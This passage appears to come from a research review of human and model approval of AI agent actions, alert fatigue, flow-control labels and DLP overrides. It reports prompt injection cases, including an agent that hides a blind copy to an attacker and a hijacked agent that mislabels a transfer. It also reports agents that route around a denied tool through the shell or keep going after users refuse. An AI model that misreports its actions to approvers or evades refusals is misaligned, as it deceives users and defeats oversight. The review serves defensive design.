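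*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how it measured alert fatigue, which was by counting alerts. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert. If clinicians override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If they wrongly override one important type but heed others, they may be misjudging that type, and stressing its severity could help more than reducing the number of alerts.

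They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. The app-store experiment comes close to this, because the researchers knew the right answer for every app and had a starting rate of 87 percent. An override rate alone is not close to such a measure, and the same caution applies to workplace software that warns about data leaks.

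### When ignoring warnings is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. The advice costs everyone effort every day, while an attack harms only a few. If following the advice lowers the yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm costs H, the advice is worth following only if

yearly cost of following it < Δp × H

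If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering, the average loss is 6 minutes per user per year. Security advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Certificate warnings were Herley's clearest case. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, because a site without one triggered no warning, and Herley knew of no user whom a certificate warning had saved from harm. Nearly every certificate warning people saw was a false alarm. Users may also lose little when an attack succeeds, because banks often refund them.

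Herley says that most of the advice probably does some good. The argument also uses average losses, which suits frequent small frauds better than a rare attack that empties a company's account. The chance of harm can also rise if attackers learn that nobody reads a warning, because they then have more reason to attempt whatever it warns about.

### From warnings to agent approvals

The same calculation works for approval prompts. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds and stopping an attack saves 10 hours. Reading prompts is then worthwhile only if at least one in 3,600 is an attack that the user would catch. With GPT-5, Prudentia required about a seventh as many approvals as the plain agent. If the remaining prompts still include all the harmful calls, each prompt is about seven times as likely to involve one.

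Fewer prompts should also slow habituation. On AgentDojo, the plain GPT-5 agent needed about 0.74 approvals per completed task, so a user would see 4.7 prompts, the daily number in the app-store experiment, after six or seven tasks. With Prudentia, that would take about fifty tasks. But more than a third of the permission lists in that experiment were risky, and attacks on an agent would presumably be much rarer, which gives users less reason to stay alert.

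Each approval prompt names its own recipient or amount, but this variation may not do much to prevent habituation. In the app-store experiment, the lists that kept the same appearance also named different permissions each time, and refusals still fell by 32 points.

Chrome's better certificate warning recommended an answer, which may be hard for an AI agent's security prompts to do. Label checks stop genuine invoices as well as forged ones, so if every prompt urged the user to refuse, most of that advice would be wrong and users would learn to ignore it.

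Agents also ask for approval in the middle of a task that the user wants done. Vance said in a talk, according to the security company Pindrop, that people were significantly less likely to ignore a warning if it didn't compete with another task. He had worked with Chrome's engineers on better times to show warnings, such as after a video ends. An agent could sometimes hold a payment until the user returns to read the results, but not if later steps depend on the payment. Refusing the ninth of ten calls may also waste the first eight.

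The other difference is that a browser writes its own warnings, which a dangerous site can't edit, while an agent may write the description of its proposed action in the approval prompt. A hijacked model can therefore describe a transfer to an attacker as "paying the Acme invoice". We can learn little about this risk from the habituation studies, because a user who reads that description carefully and believes it will still approve the payment. A safer prompt would take the recipient and amount directly from the tool call.

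## Experiments with people who approve agent actions

In 2026, several groups tested how well people stop an AI agent from doing something it shouldn't. Participants did much worse than the perfect user Kolluri and colleagues assumed when counting approvals, but better than someone who always clicks yes.

### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent permission. The 113 participants lived in the US and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which covered sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the trip plans. The user's stated goals required 11 of them. The assistant added the other 7 unasked, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

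One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had judged each action before the study began. It let 8 actions run and left 10 for the participant to decide, including all 7 unrequested ones. The third group set standing rules before the day started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

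| | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on permissions | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 points lower than when people had to approve every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three designs let most of the required actions run.

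The rules removed about 7 prompts per person, but writing them took roughly 31 seconds. The net saving of about 13 seconds could easily be due to chance, since the interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. A user writes the rules only once, so the saving might grow over later days. The results did not support Yan's preregistered predictions that standing rules would save time overall or that they would match people's earlier preferences better than model review did.

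Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule decides nothing in advance, so most of the unrequested actions came back as prompts. The 35 people in this group faced 245 unrequested actions between them:

| Rule that applied | Actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| All | 245 | 148 | 97 |

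Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Some of these approvals contradicted answers the same person had given a few minutes earlier, before the simulated day, to questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never do such a thing and then got a prompt asking to approve it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

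The private information rule was the easiest to get right. Neither action it covered had been requested, so "never" would have blocked both without stopping anything useful. But participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

### Why fewer prompts went with more approvals

Research on habituation suggests that people who see fewer prompts should read each one more carefully. Yan's participants did not behave that way. This is how often they approved each unrequested action when a prompt asked them about it:

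| Unrequested action | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
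| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column isn't a fair comparison with the other two. Everyone in the first two groups got a prompt about all seven actions, but in the third group only people who had chosen "ask" got one. That excluded the most cautious people, who had chosen "never". For the bank transactions, 10 of the 35 people with standing rules had chosen "never" for private information and 2 had chosen "allow". Of the remaining 23, 15 (65 percent) approved the action, so it ran for 17 of the 35 people, or 49 percent. That is still more than 35 percent, but the gap is about half as wide.

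Counting everyone, whichever rule they chose, applies the same correction to all seven actions. Unrequested actions then ran 60 percent of the time under standing rules, compared with 40 percent when people had to approve every action. So the departure of cautious people explains only a small part of the difference. The design as a whole let more through, but Yan's data can't show why. People who have just written rules may feel that they have already taken care of safety, or the broad categories may have made each prompt seem expected.

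Hurried clicking is a less obvious explanation. Participants with standing rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, and those who reviewed every action spent about 8. But the first group saw none of the five easiest actions, which would raise its average time per prompt.

Model review is a cleaner test of whether fewer prompts help, because that group and the approve-everything group saw the same seven unrequested actions. Model review cut the prompts from 18 to 10, so 7 in 10 concerned an unrequested action, up from 7 in 18. People in the model review group refused 54 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent in the approve-everything group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. However, a session of 18 prompts is probably too short for habituation to matter much.

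It also isn't clear how many of the approvals were mistakes. Participants read that there were no right or wrong answers, and some might have wanted the call to the airport. Leaving that action out raises the refusal rate in the approve-everything group from 60 to 68 percent. The assistant was a script, the money wasn't real, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. The prompts described each action truthfully, which a hijacked agent might not do.

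Recruitment was also uneven, because Yan first assigned people at random and then added more people to the standing-rules group alone. Only 16 of the 94 usable participants from the first stage had standing rules, but the gap between that group and the approve-everything group was similar, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2). The study has one author and covers one session of about 11 minutes, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

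### Approvals that cover similar calls

People may have chosen "ask" because the alternatives were so broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built software called Conleash that offers narrower choices. For each tool call, it records what the call may read, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. When a user approves a call, Conleash offers to approve similar ones too.

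Suppose an agent wants to search a folder of sales files for a price. The user can allow searches in that folder from then on. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home directory, Conleash prompts the user again because the search goes beyond that folder. An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would allow the second search.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people. Each completed three tasks with Conleash and three with an ordinary prompt offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Before the tasks, 3 of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away.

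People chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with Conleash, and the unlimited version in 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompt. The second figure looks low, given that 13 participants admitted to habitually choosing it. This may be because a researcher was watching each session over a video call, or because a single "always allow" removes later prompts, so a small share of decisions can cover a large share of calls.

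Reusing bounded approvals let 41.9 percent of tool calls run without a prompt. Participants rated Conleash higher on all four questions. The gap was largest on whether later actions would stay within what they had intended (a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 3). Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

Four of the six comparison tasks included an agent that overstepped, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. Conleash is designed to prompt the user again when this happens. Participants liked bounded approvals and used them, but Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused when prompted again, so the study doesn't show whether the approvals helped them catch more harmful actions.

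Users could also see more prompts in real work. The team replayed 50 sessions that six developers had recorded in their daily jobs, with 1,435 tool calls in total. By the team's own labels, 291 of these calls went beyond what the user had already approved, and Conleash flagged 278 of them, or about 5.6 new prompts per session. The developers presumably wanted many of the flagged calls.

### What the prompt shows, and who wrote it

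The October 2026 paper *Approve What, Exactly?* measured how much approval decisions depend on who writes the approval prompt, using 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent does so, but adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves that out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused when separate software built the prompt from the actual tool call, which listed both recipients.

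In tests of 23 attacks, the models refused 30 percent when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the prompt built by software. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests with the prompt built by software and none with the agent's description. Most of the refusals of harmless requests happened because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2 percent.

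These results apply to products that let a model approve actions. They also apply to people when the prompt omits a recipient, since nobody can spot an address that isn't shown. But they don't indicate how often a person would notice the extra address on an accurate prompt, because people, unlike models, may not read every field.

The paper also simulates a user who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. At the simulation's middle settings, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the agent asked about everything, 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62 percent when it never asked. The researchers chose the fatigue curve themselves, and changing it changes the ranking of the policies. Whatever the curve, asking about fewer actions also lets some harmful ones run without a prompt. Those actions accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points when the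 agent asked only about amounts and new payees.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. One of their scenarios closely resembles a flow policy. The user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the user needs to know what went into the file.

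Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. Each person used one of four prompts:

| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
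| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

In the invoice case, the most detailed prompt listed raw invoice rows as the attachment's source and the auditor as its recipient. Users had to compare this with the original instruction themselves.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from organising those facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the log or the organised version. The participants were unpaid, there were only 20 for each prompt, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis.

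Herley's calculation applies to better prompts too. With the fullest prompt, users took about 17 seconds longer than with the short one and stopped 31 more of every 100 malicious requests. If one prompt in a thousand were malicious, users would spend about 15 extra hours for each extra attack they stopped. At the study's rates, they would also refuse about 190 more harmless requests, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a difference of 7 approvals out of 120. In a product that asks often and is rarely attacked, the longer prompt would be hard to justify for every call, but it makes more sense for the few that could do serious damage.

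Labels record where data came from, so a flow policy already has the facts that the fullest prompt needs. Hossain and colleagues used a similar record to block actions automatically. In tests on one small open model, this cut the number of malicious runs that did harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The people and the software judged different cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that software should enforce a restriction when it can and prompt a person only when it can't decide.

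### When no prompt points to the problem

Approval prompts at least tell the user that there is something to decide. People do worse when they have to notice a problem themselves.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single notice at the start, 8.6 percent said yes or that they were unsure. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20.0 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work after suspicious output raised it to 25.0 percent.

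The alert helped most when the problem was easy to check. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 9.8 to 50 percent, but in a travel planning task the share rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent. Many people who missed the attack said the warnings made them trust the agent more. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 people each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The participants also never had to approve or deny a specific action.

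*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work, rather than how well they approve its actions. The study gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the fault passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, which suggests that feeling sure of a check is poor evidence of having checked properly.

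People may also relax quickly after seeing an agent fail. In the same study, participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure by the agent, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Prompts over days and weeks

Each of these experiments took place in a single session. No published study seems to have followed people's responses to agent prompts over days or weeks, as Vance and colleagues did for app permissions. Li and colleagues list such a study as a next step. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, but interviews can't measure how many fewer problems they catch.

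Such a study would need more than a falling refusal rate, because people might also learn which requests are safe. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives a way to separate the effects for decision aids in general. It splits the total effect of an aid at time t into an immediate effect and an effect of habituation:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Researchers could give the same harmful request to people who have answered an agent's prompts for three weeks and to people who saw their first prompt that day. The difference between the groups would estimate Δₜ. Harmful requests should also be much rarer than in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half of the requests were malicious, or in Yan's, where 39 percent of the actions were unrequested.

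### How strong an approval is as an exception

If users correctly refuse a share r of the harmful calls they are asked about, an attack that reaches a prompt succeeds with probability 1 − r. These are the measured rates that come closest to r:

| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approve everything | Unrequested actions | 59.6% |
| Yan, model review | Unrequested actions | 53.9% |
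| Yan, prompts under "ask" rules | Unrequested actions | 33.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Malicious requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | Malicious requests | 75.8% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden faults in code | 39.4% |
| Li and colleagues, notice at the start | Anything unusual | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues, interrupting alert | Anything unusual | 25.0% |

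Hossain and colleagues' rates are the most relevant to flow control, because their participants judged malicious requests one at a time. Participants approved about a quarter of those requests even with the fullest prompt. If each decision were independent, an attacker who triggered three prompts would succeed at least once 56 percent of the time against the fullest prompt and 91 percent against the short description. Real decisions aren't independent, since a user who spots one attack will probably distrust the next request.

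None of these experiments measured endorsement, so they don't show how often users spot an instruction planted in a document before vouching for that document.

An imperfect approver also changes how flow-control designs compare. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against Costa and colleagues' plain agent and 21 against FIDES. If the engine had asked a user about each of those attacks, and the user had caught them at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, between 37 and 84 would have succeeded against the plain agent and between 5 and 12 against FIDES. The two agents would be equally safe with a user who caught every attack, but with a realistic user, about seven times as many attacks would succeed against the plain agent because far more of them would reach a prompt.

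## What users of deployed agents do with approval prompts

Data from deployed agents can show what users click and which settings they choose, but rarely whether they chose well. Researchers in the approval experiments knew which requests a participant ought to refuse, but usually nobody knows this about the prompts people answer at work. Most of the data from deployed agents concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's own computer, and much of it comes from the companies that sell these agents.

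### Reports of lost and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing harm.

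User review contributed to 105 of the reports. Automatic approval contributed to 80, for example when the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that lets every action run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Six reports must belong to both groups, since the two counts add up to 111.

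These counts don't give a rate, because people post when something goes wrong and nobody counted the uneventful sessions. A user who reads a prompt and stops a deletion has nothing to report. Automatic approval played a part in 28 percent of the reports. If about a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, we would expect roughly that share even if prompts made no difference.

The reports suggest a limit on what flow control could have prevented. The model's own wrong action was a cause in 130 of them, and prompt injection was a cause in only 21. Flow checks don't catch a model's own mistakes, so a team that uses labels to remove approval prompts may also remove a check on the more common kind of failure. However, public reports probably undercount attacks, because people notice a deleted folder more easily than a leaked password.

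### How programmers say they decide

For the October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them, and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. 76.6 percent said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent when a request is unexpected.

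Almost everyone (98.1 percent) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But under a flow policy, a read can taint the context, so users who readily approve reads may be surprised by the prompts that follow. 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Refusing that access avoids the most restrictive labels but also prevents the agent from doing work that needs the data.

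These answers are self-reported and not quite consistent. In the same survey, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so they may care more about permissions than most users do.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The study distinguishes refusing one action, such as reading a file of passwords, from ruling out anything that would need a password, but users can't indicate which they mean with a "deny" button.

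Agents can also get around a refusal that was meant to be firm. In 77 of the file reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools did not cover its shell, the program that runs typed commands. An agent barred from opening a file with its reading tool can print the same file with a shell command. Some agents are meant to look for alternatives. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex should find a "materially safer path" after a denial, or else stop and ask the user. Flow labels give a refusal a clearer meaning for confidential data because the engine applies the same restriction to every outgoing tool it checks, but the labels don't record why the user refused.

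### Why a 97 percent approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic has published two approval rates for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Neither figure comes with a sample size, a time period or a breakdown by type of action, so the rise may only reflect a different mix of prompts.

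Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many users click reflexively, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate alone can't show how carefully users check the prompts. Suppose an agent shows 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 100, and another 200 for ordinary reasons such as a command that would take too long, approves 97 percent. A careless user who refuses 300 at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only about 3 of the dangerous ones.

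*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that answers approval requests from OpenAI's Codex in place of the user. The model approves about 99 percent of them, a rate that can't be explained by boredom. In tests on invented cases, it refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones, if those are rare. The paper doesn't report how often human users of Codex approve requests.

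A controlled test by Anthropic provides better evidence of inattention. Its 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This shows that users read some dialogs. But rejecting a plan is a normal way to steer the work, and a first plan is much more likely to need changing than a command is to be dangerous, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject more plans than commands.

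### Users who turn the prompts off

An approval rate leaves out users who no longer get prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined interactive sessions by people who had joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025. It found that new users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions. This rose with experience, to over 40 percent among users with about 750 or more sessions.

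Anthropic reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5 percent at around 10 sessions to about 9 percent. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of checking each action beforehand. That works when an agent is slowly going wrong, but it can't unsend an email.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a steady build-up of trust. It adds that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some of the change may be users setting the product to their preferences. Selection could also contribute, because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

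By August 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt.

Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow every shell command and another 43 percent have rules like the "python" one, although it isn't clear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of users with rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users had the same "python" rule.

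### What products give up for fewer prompts

A sandbox limits which files a program can change and which internet addresses it can reach, so commands can run within those limits without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that confines changes to the working folder and sends all network traffic through a program that asks the user about each new site. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

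Prudentia removed a similar share of GPT-5's approval prompts on AgentDojo, but the tasks are too different to rank the two methods. Prudentia was compared with an agent that always asks, so a team that already has a sandbox may avoid far fewer prompts by adding labels than that comparison suggests.

A sandbox doesn't track what the agent has read, so if it permits traffic to a site, the agent can send that site a public help page or a private key. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read. Sandboxes also interfere with ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites and access to graphics processors, and note that repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox push users to disable the sandbox.

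Model review saves more prompts than a sandbox can on its own. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Need to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer approves | 713 |
| Reviewer refuses, and Codex finds a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refuses, and Codex stops to ask the user | 3 |

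Model review interrupts someone for 3 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all of them. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, consistent with OpenAI's summary of "roughly 200x".

In exchange, the user gives up a firm guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. In a March 2026 test, Anthropic's own reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

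Model review may still be better than relying on tired users to approve actions. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with model review included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the difference could have other causes, since users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. That August, Anthropic made model review the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans, so its users are coming to rely less on approval prompts to supervise agents.

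### What surveys of permission designs found

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared what researchers propose with what products offer. Their May paper covers 59 academic papers and 21 production systems, as of April:

| Mechanism | Papers | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
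| Approval while the agent runs | 5 | 15 |
| Policies the user writes | 13 | 14 |
| Labels for trust and data | 8 | 0 |
| A model checks actions against the user's intent | 5 | 0 |

The zero for labels means that none of the 21 systems offered labelling to users, as far as public documentation showed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between labelling and how people think about data, and to the effort labelling takes. The last zero now looks out of date, because the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex both consider the user's intent.

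Permissions also tend to grow. Each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and only two of the 21 systems had any way to narrow it again.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (July 2026). They looked for proposals that required little work from the user, defined the policy formally, and enforced it without depending on a model's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three. They thought Prudentia came close, but marked down its enforcement for relying on the user, not for the number of prompts.

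The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or a model reviewer with few controls. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove the tool's access. Codex let users switch its reviewer on and off, but only for a whole session, so users could not have it review web requests while they approved deletions by hand.

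A product can also reduce prompts by not asking for approval. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. By default, 32 of them had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. This is compatible with the earlier survey, which counted 15 of 21 systems as offering approval at all and used a different sample.

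Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 25 applications with a sample of tools that can do lasting damage. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the tool could run without human approval. If applications asked about every tool whose developer hadn't marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4 percent. But among tools that looked risky but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. The pairs aren't weighted by how often people use them, so these figures don't predict how many prompts a user would see per day.

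### Where flow control has shipped

The clearest example is FIDES, which Microsoft includes in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. According to Microsoft, this experimental version works only in Python so far, and developers have to turn it on. It has three confidentiality levels instead of reader lists: public, private and user identity, which covers personal data and credentials.

When a call breaks a rule, the default is to block it and return an error. The developer can instead show the user an approval prompt naming the tool and the label that caused the problem. A third setting tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can check the log for calls the policy would have stopped.

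A policy can easily block legitimate work, as in Microsoft's worked example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read source files to quote from them, post public comments, and correct obvious typos in files. In the sample settings, every file it reads counts as private, and comments may contain only public data. An attacker's bug report therefore can't make it post the project's passwords. But the same rule stops the agent from quoting a line of source code in a comment, even if the project is public. Developers could avoid this by labelling files in public projects as public. The agent also can't correct a typo after reading the text of a bug report, because that text is untrusted.

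FIDES treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted but public. This default protects integrity, since an attacker's text can't pass as trusted, but it can expose confidential data. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the software will let the agent post them publicly.

Other products prevent some leaks by switching features off instead of using labels. In its default mode, Codex gives commands no network access, so they can't upload anything without approval, whatever the agent has read. Harmless network requests therefore need approval too. Claude Code's model reviewer is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties. To send them anyway, the user has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command by hand. The reviewer also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. This check resembles the permitted-flow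 rule, except that a model judges how sensitive the data is and no label follows the data from one step to the next.

No one seems to have measured how much flow policies hinder agents and their users in the field. Microsoft's documentation gives no figures on how many developers use FIDES or how often it blocks a call, and none of the studies of deployed agents covers people working with labels. A company could run FIDES in its log-only setting for a month and ask employees which of the logged calls they had wanted. This would give an over-blocking rate for the company's own mix of work, but it would not show how often a blocked agent finds a permitted route, or how carefully people answer the prompts once the policy is switched on.

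## False alarms and user overrides in data loss prevention software

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects email, files and uploads for sensitive content, such as credit card numbers or health records, and can then log the event, warn the user, ask for a reason or block the transfer. Organisations have used it for more than a decade, so it provides some of the workplace evidence that flow control for agents still lacks. A DLP rule has much the same purpose as the permitted-flow rule, but it usually depends on the text of a message, whereas a flow policy depends on where the data came from.

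### One email, from detection to override

Suppose Dana, who works in payroll, emails an accountant outside the company and pastes in six employees' Social Security numbers. Her company uses Purview, Microsoft's set of data protection tools. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* describes most of what happens next.

1. The software searches the draft for text in the form of a Social Security number. Microsoft lists further checks, such as validating the match and looking for supporting evidence close to it. The word "SSN" would count.
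2. A notice called a policy tip appears above the list of recipients while Dana is still writing.
3. Her company's rule blocks the email but allows an override. She opens the details and either types a business justification or reports a false positive.
4. The email goes out. The software logs what she entered, and an administrator can read it later.

Reporting a false positive releases the email, as giving a justification does, and nobody has to confirm the report first. Employers can also let senders override the software without giving a reason. Samuel Merritt University's *Microsoft DLP Emailing of Sensitive Data* shows staff a screen where they either report a wrong detection or confirm that they are sending sensitive data on purpose and within the rules. Some senders get a simpler box with a "Send anyway" button.

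Employers can reserve the strictest response for the most serious cases. In Microsoft's example for shared documents, sharing fewer than five pieces of personal data inside the organisation triggers only a notice, while sharing more than five triggers a block that the user can override by giving a reason. If the same document goes outside the organisation, the user can't override the block, so under that rule Dana's email would not go out.

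The example also shows that a limit on each message doesn't limit the total, as with the typed answers that each carry one bit. None of the three rules covers a document with four Social Security numbers that goes to an outsider, so Dana could send her six numbers in two batches.

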